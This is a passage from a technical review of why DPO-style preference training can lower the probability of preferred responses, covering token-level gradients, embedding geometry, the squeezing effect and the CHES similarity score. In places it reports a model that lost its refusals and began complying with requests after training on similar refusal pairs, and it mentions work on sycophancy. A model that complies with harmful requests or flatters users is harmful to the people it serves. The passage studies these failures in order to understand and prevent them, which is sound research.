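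This suggests that near-duplicates could do more damage late in training, after the model has learned the easier pairs. But this is only an illustration with fixed gradients, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. Pairs from other prompts also contribute to the sum. Razin and colleagues prove that these pairs can lower a preferred response's probability, most obviously when the same text is the rejected response elsewhere in the dataset.

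### Which tokens lose the probability

A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so one can ask which tokens are responsible. Yuan and colleagues analysed two responses of equal length that differ in one token in the middle. One of the pairs they used in a later test fits this description:

- Preferred: "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement."
- Rejected: "It has a negative sentiment based on my judgement."

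The model predicts "It has a" from the same preceding text in both responses, so the gradients for those tokens are equal and cancel.

At the token where the two responses differ, training works as intended. The log-probability of "positive" rises in proportion to 1 − p(positive) + p(negative), which is never below zero. (The paper's main text swaps the two probabilities, but its appendix has them right.) If "positive" has a probability of 0.5 and "negative" 0.3, the rise is 0.8 times the step size.

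The shared words after "positive" and "negative" can lower the preferred response's probability. Here, both responses continue with "sentiment". The update pushes its probability up after "positive", in the preferred response, and down after "negative", in the rejected one. Suppose its probability is 0.6 after "positive" and 0.4 after "negative", with only one alternative token in each case. The push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 minus its probability, so the upward push is 0.4 and the downward push is 0.6. If both pushes act on the same parameters, the net effect is downward, and the log-probability of "sentiment" in the preferred response falls by 0.16. Five shared tokens like this would cancel the whole gain at "positive", and more than five would make the preferred response less likely overall.

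The result depends on two assumptions. The first, which Yuan and colleagues took from the paper that introduced DPOP, is that the shared tokens are more likely after the preferred word than after the rejected one. This is plausible for a model fine-tuned on preferred responses, but if the shared tokens were less likely after the preferred word, they would gain probability. The second is that the two contexts share one set of logits at each position. If each context had its own logits, lowering the probability of the rejected response would not affect the preferred response, and the preferred response's shared tokens would become more likely. A real network is somewhere in between, and probably closer to full sharing when the two contexts have similar hidden embeddings.

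Some developers build pairs like this on purpose. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract information from text as JSON, a format full of brackets and field names. They made many of the rejected responses by taking a correct record and changing one label to another that the model often confused with it. They argue that ordinary DPO spreads its updates over the shared formatting and can make rare labels in the correct record less likely even as the margin improves. By the analysis above, updates to formatting before the first difference cancel out, so the wasted updates must come from the formatting after it.

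However, similar wording only roughly predicts similar gradients. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict which pairs in ordinary datasets cause displacement.

### The sentiment test

To test the token-level account, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response gave the correct label and the rejected one the opposite label. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO with four response formats:

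| Format | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. |

The preferred response gained probability only in the single-token format. It lost some with the short suffix and more with the long one, as the analysis predicts. The cosine similarity between the two gradients soon became negative for single tokens, but it was positive with the short suffix and higher still with the long one. In an example of the fourth format, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative similarity, while those for shared words had much higher similarities, some close to 1.

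This is good evidence that shared tokens after the difference lower the probability of the preferred response, because the formats differ in little else. It is weaker evidence for the exact condition on the inner product. Yuan and colleagues report that the short-suffix and long-suffix runs did not violate that condition, so the preferred response should have gained probability, but it lost probability instead. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The formulas therefore seem better at predicting which pairs will do worse than whether a particular response will rise or fall in probability.

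The single-token result doesn't hold for all one-word answers either. Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred token always gains probability if training changes only the model's last layer and the likely tokens start out equally probable. But "No" lost probability in the Persona experiment, where Razin and colleagues trained the whole network to prefer it over "Never". They show that the preferred token can't lose probability if the hidden embedding is fixed, but can if the embedding changes too, especially when the two tokens have similar unembeddings.

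If shared tokens cause the problem, reducing their influence should help, but the evidence is mixed. Dutulescu and colleagues weakened the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients aligned with those of preferred responses. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained this way scored an average of 0.97 points higher across 11 benchmarks than one trained with DPO. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of sycophancy in dialogue about autism care, tried removing shared tokens from the preference loss. The resulting model scored 87.91 on the sycophancy benchmark, compared with 92.31 for the study's main method, and its answers became longer and more repetitive. Training on shared tokens therefore also seems to help, perhaps by keeping the text around the differing words fluent.

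### Larger models on summaries

Yuan and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries for one pass, with β at 0.1 and no supervised stage beforehand. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected summaries in held-out pairs fell while the margin between them grew. The two log-probabilities also rose and fell together from one measurement to the next, as expected if their gradients were aligned. Under IPO, which in this implementation averages log-probabilities over tokens, both averages fell as well. Losses with a supervised term raised the preferred response's probability. This also fits the formulas, because a supervised term gives more weight to g⁺.

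More recent measurements show the same basic pattern. Chen and colleagues found that the two gradients usually had a positive cosine similarity in models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B. On Pythia-2.8B, DPO and IPO often lowered both probabilities.

These larger runs show that entanglement is common in ordinary preference training, but none of them compared near-duplicate pairs with distinct ones. In this line of work, the evidence that more overlap makes the preferred response's probability fall further comes mainly from GPT-2 small and a few sentence templates.

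## Which outputs gain the lost probability

The formulas for a single update show when a preferred response loses probability, but not which outputs gain it. Razin and colleagues attribute the gain to the geometry of the model's vectors. Training moves the hidden embedding in a particular direction, and tokens whose unembeddings point that way gain probability. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute it to the softmax function, which shifts probability to whichever output was already most likely when training pushes a response down. The two explanations identify different training pairs as harmful, so a developer who wants to remove those pairs needs to know which effect matters more.

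### Embedding geometry

The simplest case is a single prompt whose preferred and rejected responses are one token each. To analyse it, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden embedding as a list of numbers that training can change freely, rather than as the output of a network. Write h for the hidden embedding, and W⁺, W⁻ and W_z for the unembeddings of the preferred token, the rejected token and any third token z. A small training step adds a multiple of W⁺ − W⁻ to h. It also adds the same multiple of h to W⁺ and subtracts it from W⁻. Leaving out that shared multiple, the logits change by

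preferred token: ⟨W⁺, W⁺ − W⁻⟩ + ‖h‖²

rejected token: ⟨W⁻, W⁺ − W⁻⟩ − ‖h‖²

third token: ⟨W_z, W⁺ − W⁻⟩

A token's change in log-probability is its logit change minus the probability-weighted average logit change across all tokens. That average is the same for every token, so the third tokens that gain most are those with the largest inner product with W⁺ − W⁻.

An invented example shows how this can favour the wrong answer. The vocabulary has three tokens, and the hidden embedding is (−0.22, 0.98), with squared length 1.02. The table gives the changes for two preference pairs, "No" over "Never" and "No" over "Yes".

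| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Logit change, No over Never | Log-probability change, No over Never | Logit change, No over Yes | Log-probability change, No over Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | 0.6 | +1.42 | −0.11 | +8.82 | +5.17 |
| Never | (−2.8, −1) | 0.1 | −5.26 | −6.79 | +11.40 | +7.75 |
| Yes | (2, 1.2) | 0.3 | +4.00 | +2.47 | −9.26 | −12.91 |

When a model is trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the logit of "No" rises, but "No" still becomes less likely because its logit rises by less than the average. The average logit rises by 1.53, mostly because of "Yes".

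"Yes" gains because the subtraction removes most of the information about whether an answer is negative or positive. In this example, the first entry of each unembedding carries that information, and it is strongly negative for both "No" and "Never". Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" leaves (0.8, 2), which is mostly the second entry. That entry could stand for anything on which "No" and "Never" differ, such as how ordinary the word is as an answer, and "Yes" happens to resemble "No" in this respect. If the rejected token is "Yes" instead, the difference is (−4, −0.2), which is almost entirely about negative versus positive. "Never" then gains even more than "No", which is harmless.

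Training on similar pairs can favour an answer with the opposite meaning. The best explanation so far is that the meaning shared by the preferred and rejected tokens cancels out, so training pushes the model along whatever incidental difference is left.

The theorem ranks tokens by growth in log-probability, not by how much probability they gain. For a small step, a token's gain is roughly its current probability times its change in log-probability. In the example, "Yes" gains 0.74 units by this measure, 0.68 from "Never" and only 0.06 from "No". Likely tokens therefore have an advantage under this account too, since a token with a probability of one in a million could grow much faster in log-probability than "Yes" and still gain almost nothing at first.

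The example's result also depends on how fast the hidden embedding moves. If it moved only 80% as fast relative to the unembeddings, "No" would gain slightly instead of losing. In a real network, the hidden embedding depends on parameters in every layer, so it may not move at the speed the theorem assumes. The theorem also describes a single instant of training, and the vectors change as training continues.

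Razin and colleagues split W⁺ − W⁻ into a part along W⁺ and a part perpendicular to it. The larger the perpendicular part, the more easily a token can gain probability without resembling the preferred token. The perpendicular part was larger in all six combinations of model and tokens in the Persona experiment. For Gemma-2B with "No" preferred over "Never", it was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the part along W⁺.

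This is weak support. If two unembeddings have the same length, the right-angle part is larger whenever they point even slightly in the same direction. The right-angle part was also larger when "Yes" was preferred over "No", where only other forms of "Yes" gained probability. The most even split of the six, 0.71 to 0.67, was in one of the harmful cases, Llama-3-8B with "Sure" preferred over "Yes". The paper doesn't report a direct test of whether the tokens with the highest inner products were the ones that gained probability.

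Real training uses many pairs, which also affect where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses, training on a second prompt moves probability on the first prompt toward the second prompt's preferred token and away from its rejected one. This holds if the two prompts' hidden embeddings have a positive inner product, as they did for all the Persona prompts in all three models. Some of the lost probability could therefore go to answers that were preferred for a different prompt.

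### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland first consider the downward push on the rejected token alone, holding the hidden embedding fixed and letting only the unembeddings change. The push lowers the rejected token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's probability, so the likeliest token gets the largest boost. After the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one, tokens with a below-average boost end up less likely than before.

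For example, four tokens A, B, C and D might have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows one large downward push on D.

| Token | Probability before | Logit change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

D's probability was already near zero and fell by only 0.008, while A's rose by 0.103. The other 0.095 came from B and C, which training had not targeted.

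Ren and Sutherland prove that, in this setting, the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. What happens to the rest depends on the starting distribution. If all tokens start out equally likely, all except the rejected one gain equally. If one token already has most of the probability, nearly all the others lose some to it. These losses tend to be larger when the rejected token is very unlikely to begin with.

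In a small simulated classifier with 50 possible outputs, pushing down an output with a probability of about one in 100,000 raised the probability of the top output and lowered all the others, including three that had been fairly likely. When the top output was pushed down instead, those three gained probability. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 outputs, and a language model's vocabulary is larger still.

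If squeezing is the main cause, off-policy pairs should be the most harmful. A rejected response from a person or a different model is often one that the model in training would rarely write, so training lowers the probability of an already unlikely output. A response sampled from the model itself is more likely to be one to which it assigns high probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) applies the same framework to GRPO and attributes squeezing to which outputs are pushed down, rather than to downward pushes in general.

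### The probing experiment

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models by training Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs at a time from the Anthropic dialogues or UltraFeedback. The models are small and old by current standards.

For 500 of the training prompts, one study tracked the log-probability of many responses outside the preference pair. These included two ChatGPT rephrasings of each response in the pair, preferred responses to different questions, unrelated English sentences, and the words of the preferred response in random order.

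During supervised fine-tuning, the probability of the preferred response rose steadily, and so did that of preferred responses to other questions, though more slowly. During DPO, the probability of nearly every response fell, although preferred responses rose briefly in some models first. Rephrasings of the preferred responses fell faster than the preferred responses themselves, and rephrasings of the rejected responses fell faster still.

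The lost probability went to the model's most likely next tokens. At each position in the preferred response, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the prompt and the preceding words of that response, and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The sum over all positions rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes of DPO. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses from −130 to −90.

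This shows clearly that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but not what the model would write. The most likely tokens each follow the words of the preferred response rather than each other, so together they may not form a sensible sentence. The measure also picks the most likely token afresh each time, so it would rise in the same way if a new token overtook the old one. It therefore can't confirm that the token that was already most likely is the one that gained probability.

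Ren and Sutherland's comparison of training schedules gives some further support for squeezing. They ran DPO after zero, one or ten passes of supervised fine-tuning, and the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster after longer fine-tuning. They argue that fine-tuning concentrates the model's predictions and makes rejected responses less likely, both of which should strengthen squeezing. But gradient entanglement would lead to much the same result, because fine-tuning should also shrink the preferred responses' gradients. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, fine-tuning on the rejected responses too, slowed both the concentration of predictions and the decline in the other responses' probabilities.

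### Why squeezing alone is not enough

DPO pushes the preferred token up and the rejected token down. The upward push raises the preferred token's logit and lowers all logits in proportion to their probability, which is the reverse of squeezing. If both tokens follow the same text and the hidden embedding is fixed, the proportional changes from the two pushes cancel exactly, leaving a rise in the preferred logit and an equal fall in the rejected one.

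In the four-token example, if B is the preferred token and the step pushes B up and D down, the probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.523, 0.407, 0.067 and 0.003. A, the most likely token before the step, now loses probability.

This cancellation explains Razin and colleagues' result that a one-token preferred response can't lose probability while the hidden embedding is fixed. The example with "No" and "Never" fits this result, since freezing the hidden embedding shifts the log-probability change for "No" from −0.11 to +0.51 and the change for "Yes" from +2.47 to −0.51. So something besides squeezing must have caused the falls in the Persona experiment, and movement of the hidden embedding is the obvious candidate.

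In that experiment, "no" with a leading space replaced "Yes" among OLMo-1B's top gainers. Its average probability rose by 0.90, so it can't have started above 0.10. It also wasn't one of the fine-tuning labels, so it was almost certainly not the model's most likely token at the start. Squeezing could have helped this token once it was ahead, but it doesn't explain how the token got ahead.

Ren and Sutherland accept that the upward and downward pushes cancel when the preceding text is identical. They reply that squeezing still dominates when the two contexts are dissimilar, as they can be in long responses. The first token where two responses differ follows the same text in both, but every later token follows different text. At those later tokens, the pushes act on different hidden embeddings and cancel only in part.

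How much they cancel depends on how similar those embeddings are. In a simplified case where the two contexts have the same next-token probabilities and hidden embeddings of equal length with cosine similarity c, a fraction 1 − c of the squeezing remains. In near-duplicate pairs, c should stay close to 1 through most of the response, so little squeezing would remain. If this is right, squeezing is mainly a problem for dissimilar pairs, and near-duplicates must push probability toward unintended outputs in some other way.

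Some cancellation probably occurs even in ordinary pairs. Razin and colleagues found that, in Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings from different UltraFeedback responses were positive. But a positive inner product can be small compared with the embeddings' squared lengths, so this result doesn't show how much squeezing is left.

### Which pairs each account blames

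According to the geometric account, the most harmful pairs are those whose two responses have similar representations in the model, even if the model generated both. The squeezing account predicts the most harm when the rejected response has a low probability under the model, even if it is very different from the preferred one.

Two runs from the refusal experiment come close to testing these predictions against each other. In the run where refusal rates collapsed, the paired responses were on-policy and mostly similar. In the other run, Razin and colleagues paired a refusal with a compliant answer for each prompt, taking both from the benchmark's collection of responses by various other models. These responses were off-policy, and the two in each pair were very different. The preferred refusals gained probability in that run, and refusal rates didn't collapse.

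This favours the geometric account, but the comparison is imperfect. The learning rate for the off-policy pairs was a fifth of that for the on-policy pairs. The models may also have assigned the compliant answers a higher probability than the source of those answers suggests.

In the probing experiment, both of ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred response became less likely. If displacement were mostly a harmless shift between wordings, some paraphrases should have become more likely, as other spellings of "Yes" did in the Persona experiment. The drop is consistent with squeezing, but two paraphrases are a tiny sample of the possible ones, and ChatGPT's wording may not be what the model itself would choose.

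Preferred responses to other questions also lost probability during DPO, although the theorem about multiple prompts suggests that they might gain it. That theorem covers only one-token responses, and the responses here were long.

The two accounts may describe different parts of the same training run. Geometry could determine what happens at the first token where two responses differ, and squeezing could dominate later in the response, where the contexts diverge. Timing could also matter, because a rejected response sampled from the model starts out fairly likely, but DPO makes it unlikely, and further updates then push down an already unlikely output. Ren and Sutherland say that the papers do not contradict each other and that the details need more work. Separating the two effects would require varying the similarity of the pairs and the likelihood of the rejected responses independently,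 which neither paper did.

### Long responses and the shift from refusal to compliance

For long responses, Razin and colleagues have a formula for how fast any third response gains or loses probability, but it's too complicated to yield a general prediction. In the basic version, the preferred, rejected and third responses all start with different tokens. The change in the third response's log-probability is then the sum of three parts:

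- a constant that is the same for all such responses
- the inner product of its first token's unembedding with the difference between the first-token unembeddings of the preferred and rejected responses
- a weighted sum of inner products between its hidden embeddings, at every position, and those of the preferred and rejected responses, at every position

With three responses of 250 tokens each, the last part has 125,000 terms. Each has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on what the model predicts at the two positions. The coefficient can't be negative if the next token is the same at both positions, but can have either sign if the tokens differ.

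For the preferred response itself, Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of the corresponding coefficients in the formula were positive, on average, across three models and two datasets. They say the typical signs are hard to assess for other responses, and without them one can't tell whether resembling the preferred response raises or lowers a third response's probability. The formula does suggest that a shared opening matters, because a response that begins like the preferred one gets extra terms that generally push its probability up, and one that begins like the rejected response gets terms that push it down.

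Razin and colleagues observed the shift from refusal to compliance but did not derive it. They explain it by analogy with the one-token case. Two refusals share the meaning "I won't do this", just as "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning. If that shared meaning cancels, training pushes along the incidental differences that remain, and a compliant answer could happen to lie in that direction. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have calculated whether compliant answers lie there.

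The analogy fits the opening words poorly. If both refusals begin with "I can't", the pushes on those words cancel, but a compliant answer usually differs from a refusal at the first word. Training on this pair of refusals can therefore make "Sure" a more likely opening only indirectly, through parameters that also affect the later words. The one-token theorem doesn't cover this route because it applies only to one-token responses, which have no later words.

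Squeezing, which moves probability from a rejected response to the most likely alternative, doesn't explain the shift either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused most of the training prompts before DPO, and presumably refused even more often on those where both of its samples were refusals. The most likely alternative to a rejected refusal would normally be another refusal, so squeezing should have made the model refuse more often rather than less.

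There are many ways to refuse a request, so the probability that the preferred refusals lost could have moved harmlessly to other refusals. The open question is why refusals as a group lost so much probability. One way to find out would be to sample refusals and compliant answers for the same prompts and calculate the formula's terms for each. If the compliant answers scored consistently higher, the geometric account would explain the refusal experiment as well as the one-token cases.

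## How to measure that two responses are too similar

A developer who wants to remove harmful pairs from a dataset could compare responses by their wording, meaning, quality, hidden embeddings or gradients, and a pair can be close by one measure and far apart by another. Razin and colleagues derived a score called CHES from hidden embeddings, and in their experiments it predicted well how much a pair would lower the preferred response's probability. But CHES isn't quite a measure of similarity, and some of its success may come from the lengths of the responses.

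### Five senses of similarity

A preference pair might contain a correct solution to an equation that ends with "so x = 4" and a rejected solution that is the same except that it ends with "so x = −4". Another pair might contain two differently worded refusals, "I can't write that" and "Sorry, pyramid schemes are illegal".

| Sense | Usual measure | The two solutions | The two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
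| Wording | Edit distance | Close, one minus sign apart | Far apart, no words in common |
| Meaning | Cosine similarity under a separate embedding model | Opposite answers, though the measure may call them close | Close |
| Quality | Difference between reward scores | Far apart, since only one is right | Probably close |
| Hidden embeddings | Inner products of vectors from the model in training | Identical up to the minus sign, probably close after it | Depends on the model |
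| Gradients | Inner product of the two log-probability gradients | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Edit distance is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, often divided by length. It takes little compute because it needs no model. The paper that introduced DPOP found that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement in controlled settings, which fits the analysis of responses that differ in one token. But edit distance would not identify the two refusals as similar.

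Embedding models can find paraphrases, but their similarity scores also depend on topic and style. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) used surveys in which people wrote their opinions and rated statements from 0 to 6. It tested whether people gave higher ratings to statements whose embeddings were closer to those of their own opinions. Embeddings tuned for preferences tracked the ratings better than the base model's embeddings. On two surveys about abortion, a version adapted to the topic reached a rank correlation above 0.7 in a validation group. A developer who uses an ordinary embedding model to find pairs with the same meaning may therefore also flag pairs that take opposite sides on the same topic, which are often the most useful pairs for training.

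Shared meaning does affect how the probabilities of responses change during training. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the preferred response's probability and lowered the rejected one's. Responses with a similar meaning also gained probability, while an unrelated response's probability hardly changed. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests that it could cause displacement, which seems plausible when one pair's preferred response resembles another pair's rejected response. The experiment doesn't show that similar meaning within a pair is harmful, because the training pair's probabilities moved as intended.

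Many projects instead use the gap between the two responses' reward scores, which they already have. *COIG-P* (2025), which introduces a Chinese preference dataset, discards pairs whose gap falls below a threshold and trains a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. The model's benchmark results generally improved as the threshold rose to 2.0 points, then got worse. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains models to read text from images, also restricts the gap, on the grounds that very small gaps make the two halves of the update conflict.

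A small gap in scores is weak evidence that two responses have similar text or similar gradients, since a good poem and a good essay can both score 8. Pairs with the same gap can also have different effects. *AIR* (2025) kept the distribution of gaps the same and varied the absolute scores. Training on pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 produced a model that did 9.35 points better overall than training on pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less. Small gaps may do harm mainly because the labels are less reliable, which is a different problem from displacement.

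Comparing gradients is the most direct way to measure whether two responses are too similar, because the change in the preferred response's log-probability after a small training step is proportional to ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩, where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. But each gradient has one entry per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs two vectors of 8 billion entries for every pair. Hidden embeddings have only thousands of entries, and the model computes them whenever it processes a response.

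### How CHES follows from the theory

To compute the CHES score, one runs the model over both responses and records the hidden embedding from which it predicts each token. Write S⁺ for the sum of these embeddings over the preferred response and S⁻ for the sum over the rejected one. Then

CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. By design, the formula has the same form as the gradient expression with its sign reversed.

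Razin and colleagues prove a theorem for training on one pair of multi-token responses, again treating the hidden embeddings as numbers that training can change freely. The rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes is a positive multiple of the sum of three parts:

- a part that is never negative and so pushes the probability up
- a part that depends on the unembeddings at the first token where the responses differ, as in the one-token case
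- Σ a⁺ ⟨h⁺ᵢ, h⁺ⱼ⟩ − Σ a⁻ ⟨h⁺ᵢ, h⁻ⱼ⟩, where h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ⱼ are the hidden embeddings at individual positions and the sums run over all pairs of positions

The coefficients a⁺ and a⁻ are each the inner product of the model's prediction errors at two positions, and they measure how much those errors overlap. The error at a position is a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. The entry is 1 − p for the token that comes next and −p for every other token, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

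CHES keeps only the third part and sets every coefficient to one. The double sums then simplify to ‖S⁺‖² − ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩, and reversing the sign gives the score. Razin and colleagues justify the second step by noting that most coefficients are positive, but on average only about 69% are, so close to a third of the terms may enter the score with the wrong sign.

The simplification also discards the size of the coefficients, which may matter as much as their sign. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the same token comes next at both positions. If the model gives it a probability of 0.5 each time, both errors are (0.5, −0.5) and the coefficient is 0.5. If the model gives it 0.95 each time, the coefficient is 0.005. If the next tokens differ and each has a probability of 0.5, the coefficient is −0.5. CHES sets the coefficient to 1 in all three cases, so text that the model predicts almost perfectly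 counts as much as text it predicts poorly.

CHES therefore doesn't account for how unlikely the rejected response is. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* keeps the coefficients in its related theorem for reinforcement learning, and those coefficients are why unlikely incorrect answers worsen displacement there. If unlikely rejected responses cause much of the displacement in preference training, as the squeezing account predicts, CHES would miss some of the worst pairs.

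Because the score drops the part about unembeddings, it is always 0 when both responses are one token long. The model predicts both tokens from the same hidden embedding, so S⁺ and S⁻ are equal. "No" over "Never" and "Yes" over "No" therefore get the same score, although in the Persona experiment only "No" over "Never" moved probability to answers with the opposite meaning. This means the score can't explain the best-known example of the one-token theorem, even though it grew out of the same analysis.

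### Why CHES is not a plain similarity measure

In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, the preferred response has ten tokens. Their embeddings add up to (2, 1), which has a squared length of 5.

| Rejected response | Tokens | S⁻ | ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ | CHES | Length-normalized CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10 | (2, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Same direction, twice as long | 20 | (4, 2) | 10 | 5 | 0 |
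| Same direction, half as long | 5 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| At right angles | 10 | (−1, 2) | 0 | −5 | −0.05 |
| Near-duplicate | 10 | (2.1, 1.1) | 5.3 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

CHES gives identical responses a score of 0, which correctly predicts that an exact duplicate has no effect under DPO. A plain similarity measure would give them its highest score. The highest CHES score in the table goes to a response whose embedding vector points in the same direction as the preferred response's but is twice as long.

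The score also depends on which response is preferred. If the longer response in the second row were the preferred one, the score would be 10 − 20 = −10 instead of 5. This makes sense because the preferred response tends to lose probability when the rejected response has the larger gradient, and responses with more tokens usually have larger gradients.

To remove the effect of length, Razin and colleagues define a second version that uses averages instead of sums. With n⁺ and n⁻ for the numbers of tokens,

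length-normalized CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ / (n⁺n⁻) − ‖S⁺‖² / (n⁺)²

In the table, this normalization brings the scores of the responses that are twice and half as long back to 0, because their average embeddings are the same as the preferred response's. The normalized score still isn't a cosine similarity, because a rejected response whose average embedding points in the same direction as the preferred response's but has a larger norm would score above 0.

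The raw and normalized scores rank near-duplicates very differently. The raw score equals ⟨S⁺, S⁻ − S⁺⟩, so it is close to 0 when S⁺ and S⁻ are nearly equal. Ranking by raw score would therefore put near-duplicates well below pairs with a much longer rejected response. Ranking by normalized score should put them near the top as long as average embeddings have similar norms, because most other pairs then score below 0.

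Near-duplicates are risky mainly because the preferred response's log-probability falls so far for each unit of margin gained, and neither version measures this. If the simplification behind CHES held exactly, the margin would grow in proportion to ‖S⁺ − S⁻‖², which is 5 for the response that is twice as long and 0.02 for the near-duplicate. Dividing each score by this value gives a fall of 1 log unit per unit of margin for the longer response and 15 for the near-duplicate. CHES predicts the effect of a single training step, so it may underestimate what near-duplicates do over a long run. Nobody seems to have tried this ratio on real pairs.

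### The percentile experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the raw score on two ordinary preference datasets, a random 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and the 9,691 human-labelled pairs in AlpacaFarm, using the same three models as in the Persona experiment. For each model and dataset, they scored every pair and selected five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. On UltraFeedback, the two extreme subsets were roughly the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths of the pairs.

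They then trained the model separately on each subset for one pass of DPO (16 updates of 32 pairs) and measured the change in the average log-probability of that subset's preferred responses. They ran each case three times. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with subsets chosen by edit distance and by the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings.

On UltraFeedback, the CHES ranking perfectly matched the ranking by displacement. Preferred responses lost more probability in subsets with higher CHES percentiles, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. Neither of the other measures predicted displacement. In subsets chosen by those measures, preferred responses almost always gained probability, and the few decreases were small. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, with IPO in place of DPO, and at learning rates five times higher and two times lower.

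This is strong evidence that CHES can find the pairs responsible for displacement, but weaker evidence that their similarity causes it. Some of the highest-scoring pairs share a topic but would not strike a reader as near-duplicates. One of Llama-3-8B's top ten concerns a word problem about the price of two birdhouses. The preferred response has 210 tokens and reaches the correct answer of $32, while the rejected one has 425 tokens and becomes muddled while setting up proportions. In one of Gemma-2B's top ten pairs, both responses are tutorials for a fishtail braid, but one has 268 tokens and the other has 564.

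At the low-scoring end of Llama's ranking, the preferred response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque, and the rejected one is a 16-token placeholder with no recipe. Razin and colleagues report that the rejected response is often longer in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring ones. They explain that nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score.

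We can't tell from this experiment whether the difference in length would have predicted displacement just as well, because the researchers didn't include length among the measures they compared and ran the test only with the raw score. Low-scoring subsets also tend to have longer preferred responses. The total log-probability of a longer response can change by more for the same change per token, which could exaggerate the gap between subsets. If length explains most of the result, a developer could get much of the benefit by counting tokens.

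The test of edit distance is also limited because UltraFeedback's responses come from many different models. Even the 10% of pairs with the most similar wording may include few that differ by only a word or two. Edit distance could still be useful for a dataset built by changing one label or number in a correct answer.

The best evidence that the CHES score reflects more than length comes from Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, which used the normalized version. Among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pairs, those with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than those with one of each. The score therefore reflected something about meaning, even though it uses no labels. However, CHES can at best indicate how much probability a preferred response loses, and it doesn't predict which outputs gain that probability.

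### Later uses and tests

Later papers have cited CHES more often than they have tested it. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* discusses it only as related work. No one seems to have repeated the percentile experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, or compared the score with length. Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES improves general instruction following, and whether the score can help choose distinct pairs from a larger pool of responses.

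*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* uses a measure that takes less compute. It calls a pair noisy if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3, which means neither response is more than about 20 times as likely as the other. The preference in a noisy pair can still be correct.

Removing these pairs before DPO made little difference. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, changed by at most 0.33 points across four Mistral and Llama models. The paper concludes that the gap is an imperfect way to find ambiguous pairs and suggests that CHES might separate them better, but doesn't test it.

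The gap is a flawed measure of similarity because two unrelated responses can happen to have the same log-probability. Also, if the model assigns "so x = −4" less than a twentieth of the probability of "so x = 4", the pair falls outside the noisy group despite differing by a single token. *P²-DPO* (2026), which aims to reduce hallucination, uses the same gap for nearly the opposite purpose. It started with 5,733 pairs, kept those in the central 95% of the distribution, and discarded the rest because it treats very large gaps in either direction as less useful for training.

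A score related to CHES has been tested more directly in reinforcement learning. Ren describes how GRPO can use this score to find the tokens in wrong answers whose penalties most hinder correct ones. Training then weakens the penalty on those tokens. The comparisons included ordinary GRPO and a control that removed the influence of the same number of randomly chosen tokens, which helps show whether any benefit comes from the score or just from penalizing less. On maths problems, GRPO consistently did better with the score than without it, in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

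## Hard negatives in contrastive learning and in preference pairs

Researchers in contrastive learning were dealing with overly similar negatives several years before DPO existed. They call a negative hard if the network currently places it close to the anchor, and they found that hard negatives can speed up learning or make it fail. These findings may apply to preference pairs, because the DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative. The parallel explains fairly well why two similar responses gain or lose probability together, but not which other responses gain probability.

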